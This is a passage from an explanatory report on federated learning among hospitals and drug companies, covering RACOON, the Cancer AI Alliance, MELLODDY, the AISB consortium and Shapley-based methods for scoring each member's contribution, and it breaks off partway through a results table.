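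This changes how much a hospital can expect in return for its data. In RACOON, the value of a hospital's scans depended partly on how well its annotations matched the others', and the existing members would have had reason to turn some newcomers away. The usual argument for federated learning, by contrast, implies that any hospital with more scans is welcome. Bujotzek and colleagues suggest developing automatic checks to assess a hospital before it joins. Such checks could prevent failed experiments, but they could also exclude a hospital with unusual patients or old scanners, and a model trained without such data may fail there.

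### What a hospital loses by staying outside

Some hospitals can train a model of their own but find federated training too complicated. To see what these hospitals would miss, Bujotzek and colleagues left out each of the three hospitals with hand-drawn outlines in turn. The other two trained a federated model, and the researchers combined it with the absent hospital's own model and tested the result on that hospital's scans:

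| Measure | Hospitals that took part (95% interval) | Hospitals left out (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Dice score (higher is better) | 0.47 (0.43–0.52) | 0.46 (0.41–0.50) |
| Agreement of surfaces to within 1 mm (higher is better) | 0.39 (0.35–0.44) | 0.37 (0.33–0.41) |
| Largest distance between outlines, in mm (lower is better) | 127.9 (114.4–141.6) | 125.5 (112.1–139.9) |
| Error in volume (lower is better) | 6.2 (0.0–13.6) | 3.7 (1.2–6.1) |

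The outsiders did slightly worse on the first two measures and slightly better on the other two, and the intervals overlap. If joining made the model more accurate for a hospital than simply receiving it, the effect was too small to see here. Because both columns come from the same hospitals' test scans, a scan-by-scan comparison might still reveal a small advantage. The result might also change in a federation of 30 hospitals.

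To get this result, a hospital outside the federation needs annotated scans and a model of its own, so its radiologists still have to draw the outlines. An outside hospital without a model scored 0.42. Staying outside does spare a hospital the contract, the connection to the other hospitals and the time lost when training fails. In RACOON, nightly backups interrupted some runs, and fast machines stood idle while slow ones finished. The least effective remedy was long video calls in which engineers and hospital IT staff searched for errors together.

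The outsider also depends on the members being willing to share the model. If they publish it or license it cheaply, accuracy gives a hospital that can train its own model almost no reason to join. This kind of free riding is a worse problem than a member sending useless updates, because a hospital that never joined has broken no rule. The members could keep the model to themselves, which would make joining more attractive but would deny patients elsewhere a useful tool.

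They could also offer members something that nobody can copy along with the model, such as authorship or the chance to run their own studies across the whole network. Bujotzek and colleagues mention that chance as a benefit for future researchers now that the infrastructure exists, and the Cancer AI Alliance has made it central to what it offers.

### Four cancer centres and their sponsors

The Cancer AI Alliance began in October 2024 with four large cancer centres: Fred Hutch in Seattle, Dana-Farber in Boston, Memorial Sloan Kettering in New York and Johns Hopkins in Baltimore. Fred Hutch led the founding and secured the first funding, and its *Cancer centers launch Cancer AI Alliance to unlock discoveries, transform care* (2024) names it as the coordinating centre.

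In an interview published in Fred Hutch's *Sharing AI insights without sharing patient data* (2025), Jeff Leek, Fred Hutch's chief data officer and the alliance's scientific director, explained to staff why the alliance was needed. Each centre was building its own system for learning from its patients. A researcher in Seattle who wanted to study patients at Johns Hopkins had to set up a study, write a data-sharing protocol and negotiate a transfer agreement, then do the same for the next centre. Leek said the task was to create an incentive to break down these barriers.

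Amazon Web Services, Microsoft, the chip maker NVIDIA and the consultancies Deloitte and Slalom gave the Cancer AI Alliance its first support, worth more than $40 million in money, technology and expertise. In 2025 the non-profit Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) added $10 million in researchers' time and technical help, and Google Cloud added $10 million in computing resources, as GeekWire reported. By October 2025 the alliance put the total at $65 million. It hopes to reach $1 billion in the long run.

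The alliance launched its platform that month. It connects the records of more than a million patients, and the records stay at the four centres. According to NVIDIA (2025), the platform uses the company's FLARE software, and the centres have converted their records to a common data model. The centres store their data with different cloud companies, so the platform had to work across several of them.

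The alliance and RACOON addressed privacy at different stages. RACOON's hospitals trained on coded records and classed the resulting models as non-patient data. The alliance's centres remove identifying details from the records before training starts. If the resulting records meet HIPAA's standard for de-identification, the centres' lawyers have fewer questions to settle about how training uses them. Researchers still work under protocols that an ethics board has approved.

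The platform also withholds any result that covers fewer than five patients, as Brian Bot, director of the alliance's coordinating centre, explained in TechTarget's *CAIA turns to federated learning, AI agents for cancer research*. STRONG-AYA's minimum is ten. A lower minimum helps with rare cancers, where even four large centres may have only a handful of similar patients, but it makes those patients easier to single out.

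### The rules the members have disclosed

A steering committee of representatives from the cancer centres governs the alliance and decides who may join. Memorial Sloan Kettering has two representatives on it, and Johns Hopkins has at least two. The announcements include no mention of a seat for a technology company. If the companies have no vote, a centre that worries about commercial use of its data has one less reason not to join.

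Each centre leads two of the eight pilot projects, according to Memorial Sloan Kettering's *MSK and the Cancer AI Alliance (CAIA)*. On the same page, Memorial Sloan Kettering says it expects the alliance to create opportunities for its researchers without ruling out other partnerships. A centre with valuable data can therefore join without giving up the chance to use them elsewhere. Memorial Sloan Kettering planned to open applications in 2026 for researchers who want to use the platform.

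Leek has described the alliance's purpose as not-for-profit research open to researchers at all the member centres. Dana-Farber refers to a "unified technical, legal and governance structure", whereas RACOON uses individual contracts. But the members' announcements do not cover who owns a model, how the centres would divide income from it, who pays for a leak or what happens when a centre leaves. The centres may well have settled these points in private. Until they publish the terms, other federations can copy the alliance's committee and division of projects, but not the clauses that hospitals' lawyers argue about most.

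The announcements give one hint about how the models will be used. Eliezer Van Allen, a Dana-Farber researcher, said the alliance looked forward to sharing them with research centres across the country. That would help patients at hospitals outside the alliance. It would also let a well-equipped cancer centre outside the alliance do what RACOON's left-out hospitals could do, which is combine the shared model with its own without going through the negotiations. But the centre still couldn't use the records of a million patients to answer its own questions, and that access is probably a stronger reason to join than any single model.

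### Pilots and first results

The pilots show how researchers can benefit from that access. Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Johns Hopkins Researchers Launch Projects Under the Cancer AI Alliance* (2025) describes two of them. One adapts a large language model to health records to predict a patient's later diagnoses, treatments and test results. The other studies rare brain tumours with a mutation in the IDH gene and compares how patients at different centres have fared on new targeted drugs, because a single centre sees too few such patients to learn much from them.

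At Fred Hutch, Clemens Grassberger is building a model to predict which patients with cancer in their bones should have early radiotherapy. Up to half of patients with advanced cancer develop these tumours, too many to treat them all. He develops the model on Fred Hutch's data, then sends it to the other centres, which train it on about 70% of their records and test it on the rest. Grassberger considers the principle old, because doctors have always published what they learned from their patients without publishing the records. "What was missing was the infrastructure," he told Fred Hutch. If he is right, some apparent reluctance is actually a lack of equipment and staff, which money can fix.

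The second Fred Hutch pilot tests DataVoyager, an AI tool from Ai2 that turns a question in plain English into a statistical analysis. Two researchers will answer questions about roughly 30,000 lung cancer patients without the tool and compare their answers with the tool's.

DataVoyager also produced the alliance's first result from all four centres, a graph comparing how long lung cancer patients survived on two drugs. An Ai2 scientist described it in GeekWire's *Cancer AI Alliance says new tech platform will speed breakthroughs* as an analysis that nobody had been able to run before. It took a year from the alliance's launch and was a real achievement for institutions that had needed a separate agreement for every study. But the graph combined statistics from the four centres without training a model, so it does not show how well federated training works on the platform.

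After the launch, Fred Hutch reported that the centres were testing the eight projects and that Grassberger hoped to have a model running within months. The alliance had planned to support dozens of models and admit more members by about October 2026. As of December 2026, it does not appear to have announced a fifth centre or published results from any pilot. Delays of a few months are common in medical research. The alliance is evidence that four rival centres were willing to collaborate, but so far there is little evidence of how they have benefited.

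### Did money and equal standing persuade them?

Money clearly helped. The founding announcement named privacy rules and a lack of computing power as the two main obstacles for cancer researchers, and the sponsors supplied the computing power. Shared equally, the $65 million would be about $16 million per centre, but the centres probably received much less in cash because the total includes computing resources and the sponsors' staff time. The centres also contributed a great deal themselves. Leek spoke of hundreds of people across the organisations, and nobody has published what their time cost.

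In Leek's account of the founding, personal ties mattered at least as much. He told Becker's Hospital Review (*Cancer centers, Big Tech unite in AI push honored by Time*) that he called friends who ran data departments at the other centres and asked whether they wanted to try. Fred Hutch's board members then called friends who led technology companies. The other data chiefs already trusted the person asking, but a hospital without such connections could receive the same offer of free computing and still want to know who was behind it.

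Equal standing probably mattered too. Leek said the centres sometimes compete. The pilots were divided equally, so each centre could expect something for its own researchers however many records it brought, and nobody had to agree on what each centre's data were worth. RACOON similarly gave every hospital's update the same weight.

Distance may explain some of the cooperation between these rivals that observers would credit to their equal status. The four American centres are in different cities, as are RACOON's six hospitals. The American research on health information exchange measured competition within local markets, where a patient can easily switch to another hospital. Centres in Seattle and Baltimore rarely compete for the same patients, although they do compete for grants, staff and reputation. Cooperation would be harder between two similar hospitals in the same city, and neither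 network has reported on such a case.

The US National Cancer Institute is building a publicly funded federated network and in 2026 is paying four centres, in Florida, North Carolina, South Carolina and Texas, to take part in joint training (National Cancer Institute, *Federated learning*, 2026). This suggests that commercial sponsors are not essential, but it does not show that hospitals would join without a sponsor, because RACOON, the alliance and the institute's network all had outside money.

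Leek told Becker's Hospital Review that many other cancer centres and health systems had asked about joining because they could keep control of their data. These enquiries were not commitments, but they suggest that the arrangement appeals beyond the founders and hospitals close to them. Although the alliance has grown slowly, these hospitals may still be interested, since the founders decide when to admit them.

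The founders' terms would be difficult to extend to later members. Leek wants to include every comprehensive cancer centre in the United States, and there were 57 when the alliance began. Two pilots for each would mean 114 projects, and $65 million split among them all would give each centre about $1.1 million. The alliance would have to raise far more money or give later members less than the first four received. If it gave them less, a smaller centre would have to decide whether to join a federation in which it was not an equal.

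## Ten competing drug companies in one federation: MELLODDY

Drug companies sell rival products, so they have stronger commercial reasons to keep their data to themselves than the hospitals in RACOON and the Cancer AI Alliance, which compete for grants and staff. From June 2019 to May 2022, ten drug companies trained models together in MELLODDY (Machine Learning Ledger Orchestration for Drug Discovery). They were Amgen, Astellas, AstraZeneca, Bayer, Boehringer Ingelheim, GSK, Janssen, Merck KGaA, Novartis and Servier. The AI company Owkin coordinated the project, and Hugo Ceulemans of Janssen, part of Johnson & Johnson, led it. In Johnson & Johnson's *New research consortium seeks to accelerate drug discovery using machine learning*, Ceulemans said the project would let the companies collaborate "in their core competitive space" for the first time.

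The companies wanted to predict the results of assays, which are laboratory tests of what a molecule does, such as whether it blocks a protein or poisons cells. Good predictions help chemists decide which molecules to make and test next. No company can test every molecule in every assay, so in a table with a row for each molecule and a column for each assay, far less than 1% of the entries would be filled. According to the project's main results paper, *MELLODDY* (2022), the ten companies contributed 2.6 billion results on more than 21 million molecules from over 40,000 assays. Most were quick screening results that served only as extra training data.

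Oldenhof, Ács and colleagues (2022) explain in *Industry-Scale Orchestrated Federated Learning for Drug Discovery* that patents did not yet cover most of this data. A company that learned which molecules a rival was testing might work out the rival's business strategy.

### A shared trunk and private heads

In ordinary federated averaging, every member trains the same model with the same outputs. In MELLODDY, the companies would have had to agree on a common list of assays, revealing what each was testing for. The project avoided this by dividing the network into two parts. All ten companies trained the trunk, which turns a molecule's structure into a list of numbers. Each company also had its own output layer, called a head, which turned those numbers into predictions for that company's assays and never left the company.

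Suppose the trunk describes a molecule with the numbers 0.6 and 0.2. Company A's head multiplies them by 2 and −1 and adds the results to get a score of 1.0 for heart toxicity. Company B's head multiplies them by 0.5 and 3 and adds the results to get a score of 0.9 for blocking a cancer protein. If A's score is wrong, the training program corrects A's multipliers on A's computers and sends out only a correction to the trunk. B benefits if the corrected trunk also describes molecules better for B's assay, but B never learns that A tests for heart toxicity.

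The companies also replaced the names of the assays with column numbers before loading their data onto the platform, and only an assay's owner knew what its number stood for. Even the fact that two companies had similar molecules was sensitive, according to *Splitting chemical structure data sets for federated privacy-preserving machine learning*, so the companies had to choose molecules for training and testing without comparing their collections.

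This secrecy limited what the model could learn, because the model treated different companies' assays as separate tasks even when they tested for the same effect. *Paper comment* (2023), a review by a scientist who had worked under Ceulemans, describes the design as very secure but says it restricted learning significantly. The platform did let companies share a head for assays they were willing to disclose, such as standard safety tests that outside laboratories sell.

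### Masks, a ledger and audits

Updates to the trunk could still reveal secrets. An attacker who could see one company's update could use membership inference to tell, with over 90% accuracy, whether the company had trained on a particular molecule. Differential privacy would have made the models too inaccurate, so MELLODDY relied on secure aggregation with an extra mask.

In the earlier example, three hospitals sent masked numbers that added up to 4,400, which the coordinator could read. In MELLODDY's version, each member also adds a number known to the members but not the coordinator, such as 1,000. The coordinator would get a total of 7,400 and send it back, and each member would subtract 3,000. Owkin's server could therefore combine the updates without learning even the true total.

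The companies could read the total, so one might discover that another had trained on a certain molecule, but not which one. This protection would fail if a company left partway through, because the others could compare the trunk before and after. All ten therefore had to take part in every round. Oldenhof and colleagues suggest that contracts could allow members to join or leave only in groups.

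Their security analysis also assumed that members would follow the training procedure, even if they tried to learn secrets from it. They argue that a company that sent false updates would damage its own model more than its rivals'. This is reasonable for a company that needs the model, but one that already had a better model would have less to lose.

The ledger in the project's name is a record of operations. Software called the orchestrator assigned each training task, recorded programs and tasks, and checked permissions. It held no molecules or assay results. The record could sit on one central server or on a distributed ledger, where several parties hold copies and no single party can change an entry unnoticed. The launch announcement prominently featured Owkin's blockchain technology, but Oldenhof and colleagues describe the distributed ledger as optional. A ledger can help members find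 out who ran what, but preventing anyone from extracting information from an update depends on the masks.

MELLODDY spent the first part of the project building, testing and auditing the platform, according to CORDIS, the EU's research information service. An outside firm, Cirosec, audited the platform's security. Each drug company's security experts then examined the findings and the code, and all ten companies had to approve the platform. After that, at least three companies had to review every code change before it went live. Before the third and last audit, MELLODDY reported in an article on the platform's security that the team was more relaxed than in the first year because everyone knew what to expect.

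### Why Astellas joined

Ceulemans presented the idea to the Japanese company Astellas in 2016, three years before the project began. In an interview that MELLODDY published, Hideyoshi Fuji, who leads AI-driven drug discovery at Astellas, said the company was cautious about sharing data so closely tied to its intellectual property and at first doubted that federated learning could protect the data.

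Fuji said that frequent discussions with Ceulemans helped Astellas understand the technology and weigh its risks and benefits. The company also realised that the other drug companies had the same worries and considered security the highest priority. Another reason to join was that Astellas did not want to fall behind in AI while Google, Apple, Facebook and Amazon were moving into healthcare.

The audits cannot explain why Astellas agreed to join, because the platform did not exist yet. They mattered later, when the company had to decide whether to load its data. Fuji remembers being persuaded by a patient explanation from a scientist at a rival company who was taking the same risk. A hospital might likewise trust another hospital's data protection officer more than a software vendor. But this is one company's account in the project's own publicity, and it cannot show why other drug companies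 stayed out.

Joining was also cheaper than building such a system alone. The project received €18 million from the EU and the participating drug companies, according to Tech.eu's *EU-backed healthcare project rolls out platform for federated learning in drug discovery* (2022), which does not give the split. Computing in the third year cost $1.19 million, or about $119,000 per drug company. Staff time probably cost more. The project involved 118 people, and because only a company's own operator could enter its system, outside engineers had to help fix faults without access. One company's mistake could force all the others to repeat their work.

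### Small gains for all ten

All ten companies obtained better models on average than they could train alone. Oldenhof and colleagues report typical gains of 4% in classifying molecules as active or inactive and 2% in estimating the strength of an effect. These percentages show how much of the gap between a company's own model and a perfect one the federated model closed. *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery*, a review from September 2026, gives the range of the companies' own scores. With starting scores from the middle of each range, the gains look like this:

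| Prediction | Own model | Gap to a perfect score of 1 | Part of the gap closed | Federated model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Active or inactive | 0.70 | 0.30 | 4% | 0.712 |
| Strength of the effect | 0.35 | 0.65 | 2% | 0.363 |

The first score combines precision with the share of all active molecules that the model finds. The second is the share of variation in results that the model accounts for. The review calls the improvements modest. *Paper comment* reports gains of up to 12.5% on the first score and 4.8% on the second, and argues that even small gains matter when a company is choosing among very large numbers of molecules.

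The companies also measured how often a model could give a definite answer at a set level of confidence. *Conformal efficiency as a metric for comparative model assessment befitting federated learning* reports a median increase of 5.5% partway through the project. Oldenhof and colleagues later reported a typical increase of 10%. *Paper comment* calculates that a 5.5% increase would mean 55,000 more usable predictions per million molecules, but notes that most of these identified inactive molecules. Such predictions can help a laboratory avoid making useless molecules but are less helpful for finding promising ones.

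These tests were fairly strict because the companies kept chemically similar molecules together when they divided the data, so the models had to make predictions for unfamiliar kinds of molecules. However, the companies trained the final models on all their data, which left no unseen molecules for testing. Oldenhof and colleagues assume that these models are better than the tested ones.

A company could also compare its own models with the federated ones and use whichever worked best for each assay. Joining therefore did not mean giving up a good local model, and offering hospitals the same choice could help reassure them.

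### Where the gains were largest

The federated models improved most on assays of safety and of pharmacokinetics, which covers how the body absorbs, distributes, breaks down and removes a drug. Many companies run similar assays in these areas. A scientist who led AstraZeneca's part in the project argues in Apheris' *Where ADMET models break, and why federation is the right fix* that this overlap mattered more than the amount of data. The gains were largest where companies had similar assays and related molecules. Apheris sells federated learning to drug companies, but the explanation fits the main results paper, which found that adding data kept helping, but by less each time.

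Large contributors may have gained less than small ones. Andrew Buchanan, a former principal scientist at AstraZeneca, told Amsen (2026), in *Pharma Learns to Share as Their AI Demands More Data*, that "if you put a lot of data in, you didn't get much out," and that companies that put in a little got more out. Oldenhof and colleagues show how gains varied across the ten companies but do not relate them to the amount of data each supplied, so their results cannot confirm Buchanan's account. His account would fit with RACOON, where hospitals with weak models gained the most.

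The companies tried giving large and small contributors more equal influence over the trunk, but the federated model worked better when every data point had equal weight, which gave the largest contributors the most influence. If Buchanan is right, those contributors also benefited least from the model. Secure aggregation also made it hard to score contributions and pay companies accordingly.

All ten companies nevertheless stayed for the full three years. They apparently tolerated unequal gains in a subsidised, time-limited experiment, but this is little evidence of whether the largest contributors would have paid to continue.

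### After the grant

The original plan included a paid service to offer the technology to the rest of the industry, according to CORDIS's *Teaching machines to help with drug discovery*. The consortium's slides, *Machine Learning Ledger Orchestration for Drug Discovery*, repeated this intention while the project was running. When the project ended, Owkin invited organisations to start or join new consortia. Pharmaphorum's *Owkin taps Linux Foundation to open-source its AI learning software* reported that Owkin also made Substra, the platform's software, open source and put the Linux Foundation in charge of it.

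The ten companies do not appear to have trained together again. They planned to use the finished models in their own research, and some later joined other federations, but the shared platform did not become permanent. Ola Engkvist of AstraZeneca, who took part, described MELLODDY to Amsen as an experiment to understand the technology. Engkvist now thinks it may be better for companies to generate new data together and publish them than to make federated learning more complex.

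Five drug companies use MELLODDY's division into trunk and heads in a later network, which Apheris runs to predict pharmacokinetics and toxicity, and two more were preparing to join. Amsen writes that newer projects, including Eli Lilly's TuneLab, also apply lessons from MELLODDY.

### The AI Structural Biology consortium

Another group of drug companies, the AI Structural Biology (AISB) consortium, has since reported much larger gains. It trains models to predict the three-dimensional shape that a protein and a drug molecule form when they bind. Public data are scarce for this task. The main public archive has more than 240,000 protein structures, but only about 10,600 include an approved or experimental drug, according to Apheris' *AI Structural Biology (AISB) Network*.

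Apheris provides the software, coordinates the members and handles contracts and approvals. It does not develop drugs, so the members don't have to trust a rival to coordinate. In March 2025 it announced that AbbVie and Johnson & Johnson would train OpenFold3, an open-source model from Columbia University, on their private structures (Apheris' *AlQuraishi lab's OpenFold3 to Be Fine-Tuned with Pharma Industry Data* (2025)). The industry paid for the project. Astex, Bristol Myers Squibb and Takeda joined that October.

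Each company used 16 graphics processors for nearly a month. According to Apheris' *A new operational standard for industrial federation*, no round could begin until every company had finished the last one, so a 24-second delay at one company in each round would hold up all five by 40 minutes over 100 rounds. A company could enter a training cycle only when its equipment and security approvals were ready. Apheris says the first training run produced a finished model in less than ten weeks, but that excludes the time the companies spent on approvals and on preparing their data in a common format.

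The companies tested the model on 1,056 private structures that they had kept out of training. Training on 20,167 others improved OpenFold3 as follows, according to Apheris' *AlphaFold is running out of data*:

| Share of predictions that were accurate | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Contact area between the protein and the molecule | 35.6% | 52.1% |
| Position of the molecule | 28.9% | 46.8% |

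Each company could probably have gained some of this improvement by training OpenFold3 on its own structures. Apheris reports that the federated model also beat every model trained on one company's data, which is the more relevant comparison for a company deciding whether to join.

The members chose stricter rules on access than the Cancer AI Alliance seems to intend. A company receives a model only if it takes part in training it, and the contract gives the participating companies ownership of the parameters. In 2025, a *Nature* article quoted in Human Progress' *Drug firms are building their own version of AlphaFold* reported that there were no plans to offer the model beyond member companies. The ownership terms are hard to reconcile with Amsen's claim that the training will improve the public tool for everyone. Restricting access removes the advantage that RACOON's experiment found for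 hospitals that use the members' model without joining.

The best evidence that companies are willing to take part is that some have returned for a second project. AbbVie, Bristol Myers Squibb and Johnson & Johnson took part in the consortium's first project and have joined AstraZeneca in the second, AISB Bind, which will predict how tightly molecules bind to proteins. These three knew from experience what participation required and produced, whereas Astellas had to judge MELLODDY from a proposal. Johnson & Johnson and AstraZeneca had also taken part in MELLODDY. But only six of the consortium's nine members have joined either project, so membership does not always mean contributing data.

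### What hospitals could use

Private heads could help hospitals that study different questions or label their data differently, as RACOON's two groups did. Each hospital could keep its own way of outlining disease while sharing a trunk that recognises features of lung scans. RACOON has not tested this, and each hospital would still need enough labelled scans to train its head. MELLODDY left out assays with too few results, but a small hospital may have only small datasets to contribute.

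MELLODDY's privacy protection would be less suitable for patient records. The companies accepted that a member might discover that somebody had tested a molecule, as long as nobody could tell which company had done so. But a patient can be harmed if someone learns that their record is in the dataset, even without knowing which hospital supplied it. The rule that members should leave only in groups would also conflict with a hospital's wish to withdraw at any time.

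The drug companies had an easier legal task because their data described molecules rather than patients. They needed contracts and security approval, but they didn't need patients' consent or have to settle whether a model update counts as personal data. They could also afford experts to inspect the code. Ten hospitals could share the cost of one outside audit, though each would still need someone able to judge its findings.

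The financial case is also clearer for a drug company than for a hospital. A better prediction can save the company from making and testing a useless molecule, and it keeps the savings. When a hospital's model finds a tumour earlier, the patient benefits, but the hospital may not earn or save anything. Hospitals would also find it harder to copy the AISB consortium's restrictions on access. A drug company can reasonably keep a model from its rivals, but a publicly funded hospital that did so would be withholding a useful tool from other hospitals' patients.

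## Measuring each contributor's share

The largest contributors to MELLODDY may have gained the least, and secure aggregation made it hard for the companies to work out how much each one's data had added. RACOON and the Cancer AI Alliance avoided the problem by treating their members as equals. A hospital that expects to contribute more than its partners may not accept equal treatment, and measuring each member's contribution would give it a figure to bargain with. Most methods for measuring contributions start from the Shapley value, a 1953 rule for dividing what a group has achieved among its members.

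### Averaging over every order of joining

The first hospital to join a federation gets credit for most of what any hospital could have taught the model, while the last gets credit only for what the others lacked. The Shapley value removes this effect of timing. It is the average improvement that a hospital brings, taken over all the orders in which the members could have joined. KhademSohi, Hemmati and colleagues (2025), in *Owen Sampling Accelerates Contribution Estimation in Federated Learning*, write it as a sum:

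φᵢ = Σ [s! × (n − s − 1)! / n!] × [v(S + i) − v(S)]

Here φᵢ is hospital i's score and n is the number of hospitals. The sum covers every group S that hospital i could join, including a group with nobody in it, and s is the number of hospitals in S. The performance of a model trained by group S is v(S), so the second bracket is the improvement that hospital i brings to that group. The first bracket is the proportion of joining orders in which exactly the members of S come before i. (The exclamation mark means multiplying all the whole numbers up to that one, so 3! is 6, and 0! counts as 1.)

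This example uses three hospitals unrelated to those in the earlier examples. Hospital A alone raises the model's performance by 20 points, B by 16 and C by 4. A and B together raise it by 26, A and C by 26, and B and C by 20. All three raise it by 30.

| Order of joining | A adds | B adds | C adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 20 | 6 | 4 |
| A, C, B | 20 | 4 | 6 |
| B, A, C | 10 | 16 | 4 |
| B, C, A | 10 | 16 | 4 |
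| C, A, B | 22 | 4 | 4 |
| C, B, A | 10 | 16 | 4 |
| Average | 15.33 | 10.33 | 4.33 |

The formula gives the same result without the need to list every order. A comes first in a third of the orders, after B alone in a sixth, after C alone in a sixth, and after both in a third, so its score is 20/3 + 10/6 + 22/6 + 10/3 = 15.33.

The case for calling this fair rests on four properties:

- Efficiency: the scores add up to the whole improvement, here 30 points.
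- Symmetry: two hospitals that would add the same amount to every group get the same score.
- Null player: a hospital that adds nothing to any group scores zero.
- Additivity: if the federation adds two measures of performance together, each hospital's score is the sum of its scores on the two.

Jaramillo Velez, Biczok and colleagues note in *Beyond Leave-One-Out* (2026) that no other rule has all four properties. They consider additivity less important in federated learning and the other three essential.

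A rule that needs less computation is to remove one hospital at a time and measure how much performance drops. The model loses 10 points without A, 4 without B and 4 without C. This rates B and C as equal, although B can train a fairly useful model alone and C can't. B scores badly because its data overlap with A's, so removing B makes little difference while A remains. Their separate gains add up to 36 points, but together they gain only 26. The three scores also add up to just 18 points, which leaves 12 of the 30 unassigned.

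Not every hospital will find the Shapley value fair. It doesn't depend on the order in which members actually joined, so founders get no extra credit for joining early. It also doesn't depend on how much time or money each member spent. Hospital C scores 4.33 whether its radiologists spent a week or a year on their annotations.

### Avoiding thousands of training runs

An exact calculation needs a trained model for every possible group of hospitals, which means 2ⁿ − 1 models for n hospitals. Three hospitals need seven models and ten need 1,023. If each run took 14 hours, like the longer run in the German tissue trial, training the models for ten hospitals one after another would take about 20 months. RACOON's 38 hospitals would need about 275 billion models.

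The main shortcut is to train only the full federation's model and rebuild the other models from the updates it produced. In the earlier example of hospitals with 1,000, 3,000 and 6,000 records, a coordinator that has kept the three updates can work out, without further training, that A and B would have reached 0.35 without C. The result is only approximate after the first round, because A and B then start from a model that C helped to train. But the approximation seems good. When Jaramillo Velez and colleagues simulated nine hospitals on three sets of medical images, scores from rebuilt models ranked the hospitals almost exactly as full retraining did, with correlations of 0.97 to 0.99.

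Rebuilding a model is quick, but the coordinator still has to test it. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *GTG-Shapley*, found that testing took about 98.5% of the time in one such method with ten participants. Their own method, GTG-Shapley, reduces the number of tests in three ways:

1. It compares the federated model before and after each round. If performance has barely changed, everyone scores zero for that round.
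2. Otherwise, it samples some of the possible joining orders. It rotates the participants through the first few places, because early places earn the most credit and pure chance could give one participant too few of them.
3. It adds the updates one by one in each order and stops when little improvement remains. Participants later in the order get nothing for that order.

The third step saves time but lowers the scores of hospitals with small contributions. If the coordinator stopped once fewer than 5 points remained, the last hospital would get nothing in four of the six orders above. The highest score would stay at 15.33, but the other two would fall from 10.33 to 9 and from 4.33 to 3. A lower limit would distort the scores less but save less time.

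Liu and colleagues tested GTG-Shapley on handwritten digits with ten simulated participants. When all ten had the same kind and amount of data, it was 7.4 times as fast as the best competing method. Its scores came within 0.01 of the exact values in four of five set-ups, including those with wrong labels and with random noise added to the images. They were off by more than that when participants had different mixtures of digits, the set-up most like a federation of hospitals with different patients.

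*Reward Systems for Trustworthy Medical Federated Learning* (Pandl, Leiser and colleagues, 2025) describes SaFE, another shortcut, which was designed for healthcare institutions. Each hospital uses the finished federated model to turn its scans into short lists of numbers, then trains a very simple model on those lists. The coordinator can combine the outputs of these simple models to estimate how any group of hospitals would perform. The number of groups still doubles with each new hospital, but testing each group takes far less time.

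### Eight medical institutions in China

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2022) report in *Contribution-Aware Federated Learning for Smart Healthcare* that Yidu Cloud, a Chinese health technology company, deployed their system, which uses GTG-Shapley, in March 2021, and that eight well-established medical institutions had used it to build models that support medical decisions.

Liu's slide presentation on the system, *CAreFL*, describes three projects. One covered 62,000 leukaemia patients, one on biopsies screened 5,978 patients and selected 2,426, and one on pneumonia had 103,455 samples. Liu also explains that the scores would be useful if a drug company paid for a model that several hospitals train, because the hospitals would have to divide the payment. The practitioners whom Kuo and colleagues interviewed mostly had no interest in such scoring, but their federations typically shared a model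 rather than a payment.

A separate server calculates the scores. It receives the participants' identification numbers and queries the federation's main server about one group of participants at a time. The main server combines that group's encrypted updates into a model, and the scoring server receives the model's error and accuracy on test data. After enough queries, the scoring server returns a score for each participant and identifies the group whose model performed best.

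Liu and colleagues report that the system calculates scores 2.84 times as fast as the best existing approach. Speed matters less with eight institutions than it would with 38, since eight can form only 255 groups. The models were also 2.62% more accurate on average than those from the company's previous system, which benefits the institutions but does not show that the scores are fair. The system improves training by sending participants the best-performing intermediate model, which may combine updates from only some of them. In some rounds, that model could therefore omit the update from an institution whose data lower the test result.

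There is no sign that the scores brought in more institutions. *CAreFL*, a later journal article (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2023), still gives the number as eight. Yidu Cloud may not have wanted more, and the existing eight may have stayed partly because of the scores, but the reported benefits are speed and accuracy, not recruitment. The system shows that a company can run contribution accounting with hospitals for years, but not that the accounting would persuade a reluctant hospital to join.

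### Two methods that need no common test set

GTG-Shapley needs a set of test cases separate from the training data. Hospitals may be unable to supply one, since they joined a federation to avoid sharing patients' records. Two methods for medical images estimate contributions without such a set.

*Fair Federated Medical Image Segmentation via Client Contribution Estimation* (Jiang, Roth and colleagues, 2023) proposes FedCE, which gives a high score to a hospital that differs from the others. The first part of the score measures how much the direction of the hospital's update differs from the combined direction of the rest. For the second part, the hospital's computer removes its own update from the model and tests the remaining model on the hospital's own patients. A large error suggests that the other hospitals have few similar patients. FedCE multiplies or adds the two parts and uses the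 result, instead of the number of records, as the hospital's weight in the average.

Jiang and colleagues tried it on images of the retina from six sources and prostate MRI scans from six institutions. The table gives Dice scores for the version that multiplies the two parts:

| Images | Local models | Federated averaging | FedCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retina, average of six sites | 0.865 | 0.783 | 0.831 |
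| Retina, site 5 | 0.798 | 0.408 | 0.573 |
| Prostate, average of six sites | 0.878 | 0.878 | 0.883 |

FedCE did better than federated averaging, especially at site 5, whose images looked different from those at the other sites. But a hospital deciding whether to join will compare the federated model with one it could train alone. Site 5 would have done far better alone, and so would the six retinal sites on average. The prostate sites gained half a point out of 100 from federation. Fairer weighting can make a federation less harmful to an unusual hospital without giving that hospital a good reason to join.

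Jiang and colleagues checked the scores by removing each site in turn, and the results agreed well, with correlations of 0.95 for the retina and 0.93 for the prostate. The weights used in federated averaging had correlations of −0.40 and 0.03, so a site's number of records was a poor guide to how much the others would lose without it. However, the check has a weakness because it removes one hospital at a time, the same rule that rated B and C equal in the worked example.

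The second method, ShapFed, takes almost the opposite approach. *Redefining Contributions*, by Tastan, Fares and colleagues, uses only the model's last layer, which has a separate set of parameters for each diagnosis. For each diagnosis, the coordinator measures how closely the direction of a hospital's update matches that of the combined update. A close match earns a high score, and the hospital's average score across all diagnoses determines its weight. The coordinator can also see which diagnoses a hospital helps with.

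Tastan and colleagues tested ShapFed on 23,247 images of skin lesions from six centres. They measured balanced accuracy, which counts every diagnosis equally, however rare. The last column of the table shows the results when each centre receives its own version of the model and a centre with a lower score benefits less from joint training.

| Centre, from largest to smallest | Trained alone | Equal weights | Weights by score | Model adjusted to score |
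|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67.2% | 65.4% | 69.3% | 68.5% |
| 2 | 25.7% | 40.9% | 44.3% | 44.4% |
| 3 | 42.3% | 57.2% | 65.0% | 61.9% |
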